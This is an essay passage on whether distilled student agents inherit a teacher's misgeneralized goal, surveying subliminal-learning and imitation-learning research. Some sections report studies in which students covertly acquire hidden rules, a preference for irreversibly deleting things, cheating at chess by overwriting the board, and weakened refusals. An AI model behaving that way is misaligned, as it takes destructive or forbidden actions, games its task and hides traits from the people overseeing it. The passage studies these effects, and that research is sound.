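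Loving owls is much simpler than having a goal, though. The right move toward a goal depends on where the agent and the walls are, so the student has to acquire a rule. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a rule can pass through unrelated data too. They trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise, and then trained students on number sequences from those teachers. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and for none of the other prompts. The students also answered in French for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had not seen in training.

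Soft labels made a large difference here. The 23.5% came from students that matched the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences. A student trained on the numbers the teacher wrote needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. In another experiment, the trait was predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. Students trained on soft labels learned part of this ability, while a student trained on sampled words learned only the format of the answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes the full probabilities as a richer channel.

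### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about networks trained by gradient descent, which is not limited to language models. A simple version runs as follows. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small step to lower its own loss L_T, which for the mouse would be the policy-gradient objective with its sign reversed. Call the resulting change in its weights Δ_T. For a picture x, the teacher's outputs change by about J(x)Δ_T, where the matrix J(x) records how strongly each output depends on each weight at θ₀. The student then takes one small step, with learning rate η, to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

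$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2\right]\ \ge\ 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's step, Δ_T. Because Δ_T points downhill on L_T, the student's step also can't raise L_T, to a first approximation, even though the student never receives L_T. This holds whether the pictures are mazes or random noise.

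Because the student and teacher start from the same weights, J(x) is the same matrix for both networks, and any difference between their outputs comes from what the teacher has learned. If the student started from different random weights, most of the initial difference would come from the two starting points, and the overlap would no longer be an average of squares. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar guarantee by a different route and reports that transfer failed in its experiments without a shared initialization.

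The theorem's other conditions are also narrow. Each network takes a single small step, the student matches the teacher's outputs directly instead of sampled actions, and nobody filters the record. Real training breaks at least the first condition, because a mouse trained for 200 million steps has moved far from its initial weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that a teacher that has moved further gives the student a clearer signal at first, but that the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change over a long training run.

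Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is weak, because the overlap can be zero and because it doesn't cover behaviour in every new maze. Suppose training raises two of the teacher's weights, the first by 2 units and the second by 1. The student's record comes from mazes where the outputs depend only on the first weight, so the student raises that weight and leaves the second alone. It has moved partly in the teacher's direction. But in a new maze where the preference for the corner equals three times the second weight, minus the first weight, training has raised the teacher's preference by 1, while imitation has lowered the student's.

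The guarantee about L_T doesn't help with this either, because L_T is the mouse's loss on its training mazes, where a student could do well with either goal. The theorem supports the inheritance view only by showing that the student is pulled towards the teacher's weights. Only experiments can show whether that pull also gives the student the teacher's goal.

The nearest experiment in a small network uses handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, gave a classifier ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of test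 digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across the 100 random seeds.

The researchers also found that about 78% of the student's updates pointed very slightly in a direction that would improve digit classification. When they removed that component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but classified only 10% of the digits correctly. So a weak tendency to move towards the teacher can persist over many steps and add up to a real ability, even though the theorem covers only a single step.

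### An unsafe preference passed on by agents

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) comes closer than the digit and owl experiments to testing an agent that chooses what to do. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, which gave it a general tendency to delete. This teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. The researchers discarded the plans that mentioned destructive actions and trained a student from the same base model on the rest. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a reversible action.

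The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the format of the teacher's plans rather than from its preference. The plans were short and went straight to a single action, so students learned to act at once, and sometimes that action was destructive. To measure this effect, the researchers trained another teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions in place of destructive ones. Its students chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

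The difference was clearer when agents could look things up before acting and their actions took effect. The biased teacher's students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the other teacher's students and 6.4% for the original model. The biased teacher's students still scored close to the original model on standard tests. They also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete, so their preference, like a proxy goal, showed where the task allowed it.

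Copying visible choices does not easily explain the student's preference. The biased teacher's plans that survived filtering contained milder actions than the other teacher's, so a student that copied those actions would have become more cautious. But the filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the other teacher's, so the student may have learned something from which tasks remained. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the preference.

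The results also varied a lot between training runs, with three runs of the same experiment giving 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When the student was a Qwen model instead of a Llama, it averaged 25.5% against a baseline of 16.2%, but one of the three runs was well below the baseline. If that increase is real, part of the preference can pass without shared internals. Another teacher learned to destroy things only when given a trigger phrase, and its students did not pick up the rule at all. Dubiński and colleagues transferred a conditional rule using soft labels and much more data, so the failure may be due to a weak signal.

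A student could prefer to delete without pursuing any particular outcome, since this is still a preference between kinds of action. Dubiński and colleagues tested something slightly more like a goal, using a chess game that an agent can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They steered the teacher to cheat and trained students only on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. Here too, the base model already did so sometimes, in 10.9% of games.

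### How much gets through

Most of these students acquired only part of the trait. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the share directly. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by a controlled amount, had it answer only harmless questions, and trained students on the answers. They define the *transfer ratio* as

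$$\tau=\frac{\text{rate in the changed teacher's student}-\text{rate in the control student}}{\text{rate in the changed teacher}-\text{rate in the unchanged teacher}}$$

where the rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. At the strongest setting for Qwen2.5, the teacher's rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student's rate was 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unchanged teacher, so the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama-2, the ratio stayed near zero even when the teacher complied with 45% of requests, and rose to between 0.25 and 0.32 only after the teacher's refusals had almost completely broken down.

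The same measure would work for the mouse, using how often it runs to an empty corner instead of compliance. If the Llama-2 result carries over, a teacher with a mild preference for the corner might pass none of that preference to its student.

The student may also inherit mostly mistakes from its teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained over 4,000 networks on images, sound and text. In their main experiments, each student had the same architecture and initial weights as its teacher. They compared the students with two kinds of control network that also started from those weights. One learned from the true labels alone, with the data in a different order. The other learned from the true labels plus targets that gave every class the same probability. If a student agrees with its teacher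 more than the controls do, the extra agreement should come from the teacher.

Where transfer was substantial, the students' extra agreement with the teacher was mainly on inputs that the teacher got wrong. The clearest case is an image network whose teacher trained on distorted pictures. When the teacher's outputs made up 90% of the student's training signal, agreement on the teacher's errors rose by about 12 percentage points over the better control, and agreement on its correct answers rose far less. With teachers trained on undistorted pictures, agreement on errors rose by only about 0.2 points.

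Some of this imbalance comes from the method. The controls also learn the right answers from the true labels, so they agree with the teacher wherever both are right. The teacher's influence is therefore easiest to detect in errors. This helps tests of inheritance, because running to an empty corner is an error of this kind.

The contrast between the two sets of teachers gives less support to the inheritance view. The teachers that passed on almost nothing had fitted their training pictures nearly perfectly, so their outputs on those pictures contained little information beyond the true labels. The corner-running mouse is also nearly perfect in its training mazes. Unless it still gives some probability to other moves, its outputs may carry little information about the teacher for a student to learn. Transfer was marginal in several other experiments too, and the uninformative targets often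 produced the most accurate students. A student's success in the training mazes is therefore not evidence that it has inherited anything from the teacher.

### The dispute over LoRA

In 2026, two groups questioned how general subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it in open models to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the model's original weights W₀ and trains only a small addition to them:

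$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The *rank* r is their shared narrow dimension, and α sets the size of the addition. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 57,000.

Nief and colleagues repeated the animal experiment, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B, with ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. The effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. The untuned model mentioned cats in 9.5% of answers. Students of a cat-loving teacher mentioned them in 39.0% at rank 8 but only 1.4% at rank 128. For eagles, the rate peaked at 71.9% at rank 128 and fell to 6.5% at rank 512, close to the baseline of 4.7%. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

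The effect also depended on the surrounding text. Students of a wolf-loving teacher, trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when the test included that instruction. Without it, the rate was at most 13%, against a baseline of 8.9%. Applying the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the instruction recovered most of the effect. The students had learned something closer to a reaction to familiar text than a lasting change in preferences.

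One plausible explanation is that a student can match the teacher's numbers either by learning their statistics directly or by acquiring the preference that shifted them. The preference may be easier to learn when few weights are adjustable, and unnecessary when many are. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three open models. They got no effect with plain gradient descent, but Nief and colleagues found that it worked about as well as the usual training algorithm.

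These results don't refute the theorem, since the students took many steps on sampled and filtered text. But they do show that a guarantee that the student won't move away from the teacher can have no practical effect in a large model. The strong original results with OpenAI's models remain unexplained, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments on deletion, French answers, cheating at chess and refusals all used LoRA or a close variant, so those effects might also shrink or disappear with full fine-tuning.

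The results from small networks still stand because they don't depend on LoRA. Kitkana and Arora trained every weight of their digit classifier, and Mason-Williams and colleagues trained their main students from the teacher's initial weights without LoRA. A student in the cheese maze would be a small network trained in full from random weights, so these results are a better guide to what it would do.

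### What the view predicts for the mouse's student

The clearest prediction concerns initial weights. Suppose an experimenter starts one group of students from the random weights the mouse had before training, and another group from fresh random weights. Both groups learn from the same record, with the cheese always in the corner, and then face mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the teacher's own mechanism reaches the student, the first group should run to the empty corner more often than the second, and just as competently.

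The teacher's training turned particular features of its random network into detectors for walls and corners. A student with the same initial weights has the same raw features in the same places, so matching a small quirk in the teacher's probabilities tends to change the same parts of the network. A freshly initialized student would have to produce that quirk with other features, which may be unrelated to corners. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about language models, arguing that a student can recover a bias from the teacher's outputs only if it shares the structures that turned the bias into outputs. Fresh students can still inherit whatever the record shows openly, but not what depends on a shared start. The inheritance view therefore has the least support for fresh students, which are the usual kind in distillation.

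The gap between the groups should be wider with soft labels than with labels that record only the teacher's highest-rated move. It should also depend on how long the teacher has trained. If *Quantum Subliminal Learning* is right about teachers that have moved far from their initial weights, students of a half-trained mouse might recover a larger share of its preferences than students of a fully trained one.

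A gap alone would not prove transmission, because initial weights can themselves favour a goal. The first group might run to the corner for the same reason the mouse did, without learning anything from the mouse's outputs. To measure that tendency, a control network could start from the mouse's initial weights and train on reward with a different sequence of mazes, much like the label-trained control of Mason-Williams and colleagues. Students of a cheese-seeking mouse with the same initial weights would be a further check.

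The corner maze may also make it hard to detect a difference between students that start from the teacher's initial weights and fresh students. Agents trained on reward there run to the corner whatever their seed, and if fresh students do the same, both groups will reach the corner close to 100% of the time. The yellow-line maze is a better test because preferences there vary with the seed. The inheritance view predicts that students starting from a teacher's initial weights will share its preference more often than fresh students trained on the same record.

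## The view that the student copies surface behaviour

A student might predict the mouse's recorded moves well enough using a large set of responses to nearby walls, without representing a destination. The inheritance view, by contrast, assumes that predicting those moves takes something like the mouse's own mechanism for reaching the corner. If the student learned only responses to walls, the teacher's goal misgeneralization would become a capability failure in the student.

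Most support for this view comes from research on imitation learning, which has found several ways a student can predict its teacher well and still act badly.

### Small errors that add up

One wrong move can take the student off the teacher's path and so lead to more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on this *compounding error*. Let T be the number of steps in a trial and ε the student's average rate of wrong moves on the states the teacher visits. Let J be the expected total cost of a trial, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

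$$J(\pi_{\text{student}})\;\le\;J(\pi_{\text{teacher}})+T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of T arises because the student has T chances to leave the teacher's path, so the probability that it ever leaves is at most Tε. The other arises because, once off the path, the student may do badly on every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

Suppose a student errs on 1% of the teacher's states and never recovers, so that every move after its first mistake is also wrong. In a trial of 20 steps, it leaves the path 18% of the time and makes about 2 wrong moves on average. Twenty unconnected predictions with the same error rate would give only 0.2. In a trial of 40 steps, the average rises to 7.2 wrong moves, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. (The bound allows 4 and 16.)

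The assumption that the student never recovers is pessimistic for a maze, where a mouse can usually undo a wrong step by going back. Ross and colleagues show that if the student's error rate is ε on the states it reaches itself, it loses at most uTε steps compared with the teacher in a T-step trial, where u is the most steps one wrong move could lose if the teacher took over immediately afterwards. If u is about 2, the bound for a 40-step trial falls from 16 steps to 0.8.

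But a student trained only on the teacher's states may never have learned to return to them. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, point out that the usual loss constrains a network only at the recorded states, so its output between and beyond them can vary erratically. They improved performance by 15–46% in simulated control and robot tasks by having the policy look up similar recorded states each time it acted. The original students evidently failed partly because they weren't using information that was already in their training data.

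In later theoretical work, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the penalty can grow more slowly than the quadratic bound allows. They studied students that use one network for every step and are trained with the cross-entropy loss. If the teacher is deterministic and the student's network can represent it, the penalty grows at most in proportion to the length of the trial. If the total reward also has a fixed limit, as it does in the cheese maze, the penalty doesn't grow with length at all. This is because the cross-entropy losses along a route add up to the negative log-probability of the whole route, so a student that makes this sum small is fitting entire routes. In their experiments with a simulated walking task and an Atari game, students did no worse as the trials got longer.

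A student with the mouse's architecture is close to this favourable case, but a much smaller student may not be. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can grow with length again when the student's network can't represent its teacher.

All of these results assume that the student acts in the same kind of mazes it learned from. When the cheese is moved, even the first picture is unlike anything in the record, so the bounds no longer apply. Compounding error should also cause failures in new mazes where the cheese is still in the corner, especially on long routes. If the student solves those mazes, compounding error on its own is a poor explanation for why it gets lost when the cheese is moved.

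### Responding to the wrong cue

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a different failure, in which the student bases its actions on something that only accompanies the teacher's action. They imagine two networks that learn to drive by imitation. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, nothing prompts it to start braking, because the light stays off until it brakes. The second network has to learn when to brake from the pedestrian in front of the car.

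"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments on a simple driving problem, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In each case, identical networks were trained on the same demonstrations, but only some received extra information. For the Atari games, half of the networks saw a small symbol on the screen showing the demonstrator's previous action. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. In Pong, those that saw the symbol predicted them slightly better than the others but scored worse when they played. Across the tasks, students given the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. Accurate prediction of held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a student can do the task.

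The mouse's record also contains cues that correlate with the correct move but don't determine it. Because the cheese is always in the upper right, "up" and "right" are usually good guesses, and certain arrangements of nearby walls often occur with one or the other. A student that relied on these cues couldn't find a route when they were wrong.

Causal confusion can still produce a student with a goal. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the cheese is a misleading cue, because it always lies where the mouse is going but doesn't affect the mouse's moves. A student that followed the cheese would have misidentified the cause of its teacher's moves, but would still reach the cheese competently in new mazes. So causal confusion supports the surface view only if the student learns cues that can't guide it through an unfamiliar maze. Otherwise it supports the view that students learn goals of their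 own.

### Repeating the last move

One convenient cue is the teacher's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call it the *copycat problem* when a student learns to repeat that action. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. The recorded driver brakes until the light turns green, then accelerates. A student that always repeats the last action matches the driver at every moment except when the light changes, but if it were driving, it would keep braking and the car would never move.

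Wen and colleagues argue that this happens when the teacher's actions are strongly correlated over time and the student can work out the previous action from its input. They gave students the two most recent observations in six simulated robot tasks and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. The students' actions were more predictable than the teacher's in all six tasks. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the teacher's. Some students that should have learned to run never left their resting position.

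Giving a student more history can thus make it perform worse even as its predictions improve. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results of an earlier experiment with simulated driving, where networks given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than networks without it. When driving in the simulator, the networks with history covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

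Routes through a maze also often repeat the same move. If a route has 20 moves and 4 changes of direction, repeating the previous move is correct for 15 of the last 19. But the mouse chooses each move from the current picture alone, and a student that sees only that picture generally can't tell what its last move was. The copycat problem is therefore a danger mainly for students that have a memory or see several frames at once, and an experimenter can avoid using such students.

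But memory isn't always harmful. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found that robot students with a long enough history did best when their demonstrators had relied on memory. In their experiments, the mismatch between a demonstrator with memory and a student without it mattered more than compounding error. The mouse experiment doesn't have this mismatch because neither network needs memory.

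### Whose states the student learns from

Compounding error depends on which states the student learns from. Czarnecki and colleagues measured this effect in 1,000 random gridworlds of 20×20 squares. In each world they trained a teacher and then several students, all of which learned to match the teacher's action probabilities. In *teacher-driven* distillation, the students learned on states the teacher visited, and in *student-driven* (also called on-policy) distillation, they learned on states they visited themselves. A third group learned on states reached by random moves.

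Student-driven students matched the teacher better than teacher-driven ones did on the states the students themselves reached and across the whole grid. Teacher-driven students matched it better only on the states the teacher visited. Student-driven students also needed about a third as many training steps as teacher-driven ones to perform as well as the teacher. Students trained on random moves eventually matched the teacher best over the whole grid, but they took around ten times as long as student-driven ones to reach its performance. The gap between teacher-driven and student-driven training shrank when the teacher acted more randomly, because a more random teacher visits more of the grid.

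These results show an extreme case of surface copying, because each policy was a table with a separate entry for every square. Learning the right move on one square didn't help the student on any other, so a teacher-driven student learned moves only for the squares where it saw the teacher act. A neural network shares its weights across all squares and mazes, so it can apply what it learns in one place to another, which may make the difference between the two methods smaller. Czarnecki and colleagues also trained and tested each student in the same world, so their experiment doesn't show how either method affects behaviour in a new maze.

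### The Labyrinth benchmark

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) tested that directly in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*. Their benchmark, Labyrinth, closely resembles the corner maze. The student sees an image of a small grid with walls, a start in the lower left and a goal in the upper right. A search program finds the shortest routes through 100 labyrinths, and the student learns from those routes. The test set has 100 labyrinths with different walls. Other tests keep the walls and move only the start or both the start and the goal.

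Gavenski and Rodrigues compared six imitation methods on 5×5 grids, and none solved more than 5% of the test labyrinths. The table shows how often students reached the goal under ordinary imitation from recorded moves and under DAgger, which also labels the states the student reaches. It includes ordinary imitation with ten times as much training and with a larger image network, ResNet-18.

| Student | Training labyrinths | New walls | New start | New start and goal |
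|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 37% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| DAgger | 57% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| Ordinary imitation, longer training | 100% | 34% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ordinary imitation, ResNet-18 | 100% | 53% | Not reported | Not reported |

The DAgger result suggests that drifting off the path was not the main problem in new labyrinths. Labels on the student's own states raised its success rate by 20 percentage points in the training labyrinths but by only 2 in the test labyrinths. Gavenski and Rodrigues also looked at which training pictures a student's network treated as most similar to a new one. The green diamond, which is the equivalent of the mouse, was often in a different place in the two pictures, but the walls around it were similar, as one would expect if the student responds to nearby walls.

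The same experiments give reasons to doubt this view. Ordinary imitation with the small network solved only 37% of the labyrinths it trained on, so it had not learned even its examples. Longer training and a better network raised success on new walls from 2% to 53%, with at most 100 training labyrinths. A student that solves half of the labyrinths it has never seen has learned something that carries over, even if not reliably, though Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that even the better students had not learned to navigate.

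The benchmark counts only arrivals at the goal, so its scores can't distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure. A student that ran competently to the empty upper right corner and stayed there would score 0%, and so would one that bumped into a wall until time ran out. This ambiguity weakens what looks like the best evidence for the surface view, which is that every method scored 0% once the goal had moved along with the start (last column). Goal misgeneralization is worth taking seriously as an explanation, because the students succeeded slightly more often from new starts than from the original one. Researchers could find out which failure occurred by recording where these students went.

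Agents trained by imitation and agents trained on reward can both have trouble with new destinations. In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues trained agents in fixed mazes, each with 20 objects, and told the agent which object to reach. Fifteen objects served as targets in training, and the agent passed the other five but was never sent to them. Students trained by imitation could reach the usual targets from new starting points but did far worse when sent to one of the other five. Agents trained on reward in a similar set of mazes showed the same gap.

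### Whether varied levels leave anything to copy

Those who think the student is goal-directed can reply that 100 labyrinths are too few, because even reward-trained agents memorise when they train on a small number of levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, reports that agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the levels came in random order, the same agents showed that they had learned almost nothing general. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that agents did well on unseen gridworlds after training on 10,000 levels. In Procgen games, 200 levels were not enough for agents to do well on unseen levels, but with 1,000 the gap between old and new levels narrowed. These agents trained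 on reward, some with imitation added, so the numbers are only a rough guide for pure imitators.

The corner-running mouse trained on 100,000 mazes, and it can supply its student with routes through as many more as the experimenter generates. A student can't store a response to every picture from that many mazes. It also can't rely only on nearby walls, because the correct turn at a fork may depend on a dead end ten squares away. To predict the teacher's turn at such a fork, the student has to account for distant walls and where the route ends.

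A student that had copied only a simple habit would often fail to reach the corner. In the Cheese in the Corner gridworld, the corner is the top left, and each otherwise open square has a 25% chance of being a wall. A mouse that steps up when it can, and otherwise left, has a 1 in 16 chance at each step of finding both squares blocked and getting stuck. It therefore completes 12 such steps about 46% of the time, and less often if it reaches an edge early, where only one of the two moves is still useful. A student that reaches the corner in nearly every new maze must have learned more than this. Some distilled agents outscore their teachers on new levels, which is hard to explain if they have only copied a routine.

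This reply is convincing about walls but less so about cheese, because even a huge record contains no maze with the cheese away from the corner. But the teacher's training included no such maze either, and the teacher still navigates well when the cheese moves. Since the student may have the same architecture, defenders of the surface view must explain why imitation in particular would make it more fragile than the teacher.

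The most plausible reason is that the mouse learned from its own early mistakes, whereas a teacher-driven student sees only the finished routes. Student-driven distillation removes most of this difference. The surface view is therefore most credible for a small student that learns from a nearly deterministic teacher's recorded routes in a few hundred mazes. It is much less credible for a student that has its teacher's architecture and gets labels on its own states in 100,000 mazes.

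### What moving the cheese would show

An experimenter can decide between the two sides by testing the student in new mazes where the cheese has moved and the teacher still reaches the empty corner. If the student usually reaches neither the corner nor the cheese, and instead circles, stops or pushes against walls, the surface view gains support. If it takes short routes to the same kind of destination in maze after maze, the reply is right. That destination can be either the corner or the cheese, because a student without a goal would not reliably reach either.

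A second test in the same mazes, with the cheese back in the corner, would help explain any failure. A student that gets lost in both tests has probably learned responses to walls that don't work in new mazes. A student that gets lost only when the cheese moves was depending on the cheese as a cue without being able to travel to it. If student-driven training in corner-cheese mazes fixes the problem, the student was probably drifting into places its teacher had never shown it.

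The student can also look lost when it isn't, because of how it chooses its moves. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested reward-trained agents on new levels, either drawing each move at random from the agent's probabilities or always taking the most probable one. In a digging game called Miner, the first method gave 5.1 times the score of an agent that moves completely at random. With the second, the same networks scored about half as much as the random agent. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its most probable move may repeat a failing sequence forever, whereas an occasional random move would free it. But in two other games, always taking the most probable move worked better. An experimenter should therefore run the student both ways, and compare it with a mouse that moves at random, before concluding that it can't navigate.

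## The view that the student settles on a goal of its own

A record made only in mazes with the cheese in the corner fits more than one goal, such as reaching the cheese or reaching the corner. On the third view, the student settles on a goal independently, and that goal may differ from its teacher's.

If the student settles on its own goal, it could turn out better or worse than its teacher. It might go to the cheese after copying a mouse that ran to the corner, or run to the corner after copying a mouse that went to the cheese. Researchers have seen other kinds of students do better than their teachers, and have also seen them do worse.

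### Students that outscored their teachers

The clearest case comes from labelling photographs. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks for 2,500 passes over a standard collection of photographs but altered the data for the first 1,000. In one version, all the labels started out wrong and the researchers gradually corrected them. In another, the network saw only a small part of the collection at first. After the last 1,500 passes, all on clean data, the networks labelled their training photographs almost as well as normally trained ones but did much worse on new photographs.

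The researchers then trained fresh networks only on the labels these damaged teachers gave the training photographs. The students did as well on new photographs as a network trained on clean data from the start. The teachers' fault showed only on new photographs, and the students were trained only on the teachers' labels for old ones, so they had nothing to copy the fault from. Similarly, a preference for the corner shows only when the cheese moves.

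But a fresh start helped these students because an undamaged network generalizes well from correctly labelled photographs. In the corner maze, fresh networks trained on reward run to the corner regardless of their seed, so a student that starts afresh there may make the same mistake.

Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to *legacy features*, which a network learns early and tends to keep if they are useful enough, even when better ones are available. In a follow-up test, early features that were moderately useful for the final task did the most harm, while almost useless ones did little. Agents trained on reward are vulnerable to this problem because their data change as they improve. An untrained mouse mostly sees squares near its starting point and may keep features that suited those squares.

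To avoid this, Igl and colleagues interrupted PPO training at intervals, trained a fresh student to match the current agent, and continued training with the student instead. With 500 training levels in each of six Procgen games, this gave higher average scores on new levels than ordinary PPO. In one game, Climber, scores improved only on new levels, as one would expect if the fresh network had learned better features. However, the students also learned from reward while they imitated, and they did worse when trained without the reward.

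In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) trained fresh students to match their teachers' action probabilities on recorded states, without any reward. The teachers were PPO agents trained on only 10 levels of each Procgen game. On new levels, the students generally matched or beat their teachers, with clear gains in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight.

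Lyle and colleagues trace the teachers' weakness to the way a critic learns. In *temporal-difference learning*, the critic adjusts its estimate for one state towards the reward it receives plus its own estimate for the next state. Its error can be written as a sum of patterns over all the states. If the critic is a simple table with one entry per state, the error in pattern i shrinks with training time t as

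$$e_i(t)=e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)\,t}\,e_i(0)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. λ_i is close to 1 for a smooth pattern, which hardly changes from one step to the next, and close to −1 for a jagged one, which flips at every step. With γ = 0.99, the error shrinks at a rate of 0.01 for a constant pattern and 1.99 for a flipping one, about 200 times as fast. The critic therefore gets the jagged details right long before the broad layout.

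If a network's early training targets differ sharply between similar states, it learns to treat those states separately, which is closer to memorizing than to generalizing. PPO agents often use the same layers for the critic and the policy, so fitting the critic to such targets affects the policy too. A newly initialized student learns only from the finished policy and skips this phase.

The advantage does not always appear. In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2024) trained PPO teachers on 200 levels of four Procgen games and compared three ways of training students. The table gives the students' scores on new levels as multiples of their teachers' scores.

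| Student's size | Imitation on the teacher's states | Imitation on the student's own states | Imitation on its own states, plus reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the teacher | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Same size | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Larger | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The students that only imitated did worse than their teachers at every size. One possible reason for the conflict with Lyle and colleagues is that Spigler's teachers had separate networks for the policy and the critic. If the critic's early targets cause the damage, these policies suffered less of it, so a fresh student had less to avoid. Spigler's teachers also trained on 20 times as many levels, and none of the four games is among the five where Lyle and colleagues saw clear gains.

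In another of Spigler's experiments, the students did inherit their teachers' fault. He added random noise to the teachers' weights, which cut their Procgen scores to 0.65 of the original. Students that only imitated these teachers did about as badly, scoring 0.63 or 0.64 of the original. Noise spoils a teacher's moves in the recorded levels as well as in new ones, so the record includes bad moves. The corner-running mouse is more like the photograph teachers, since its moves in the training mazes are correct.

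All of these game experiments measured return, not goals. In new mazes with the cheese in the corner, an agent that runs to the corner can earn the same return as one that seeks the cheese. A fresh student could therefore navigate better than the mouse and still run to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

### One student with several teachers

A student can also do better than its teachers if the teachers have different faults. Guillet, Wilson and colleagues tested this in *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a task where an agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They gave the agent 30 numbers, made up of the three that completely describe the pendulum and a set of decoys. Some decoys were combinations of the three real numbers, in proportions that changed from level to level. Others were noisy combinations,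 copies or pure noise.

Each of 12 experts was trained on a different level and relied on decoys as well as the three real numbers. A single student that imitated all 12 relied only on the real numbers. Most of this effect appeared with as few as four experts. A decoy that indicated a push to the left in one level could indicate a push to the right in another, so it didn't help the student predict all the experts at once.

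The same reasoning suggests a way to get a cheese-seeking student from mice that all have wrong goals. Suppose four mice each train with the cheese in a different corner, and each learns to run to its own corner. A student that imitates all four in their own training mazes sees routes to every corner, and only the cheese's position predicts which corner a route leads to. With a single corner-running teacher, every route leads to the same corner, so nothing in training discourages the student from learning to run there.

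The researchers' test on CoinRun illustrates that problem. They trained 50 experts on one level each and then trained one student on all of them. An expert's skill generally did not carry over to other levels, but the student solved more than half of 100 new ones. The student also had to capture information from the experts' internal features, so it learned from more than their actions. Running right while jumping is often enough to finish a CoinRun level, and most of the student's failures came from enemies in the path of an agent that does this.

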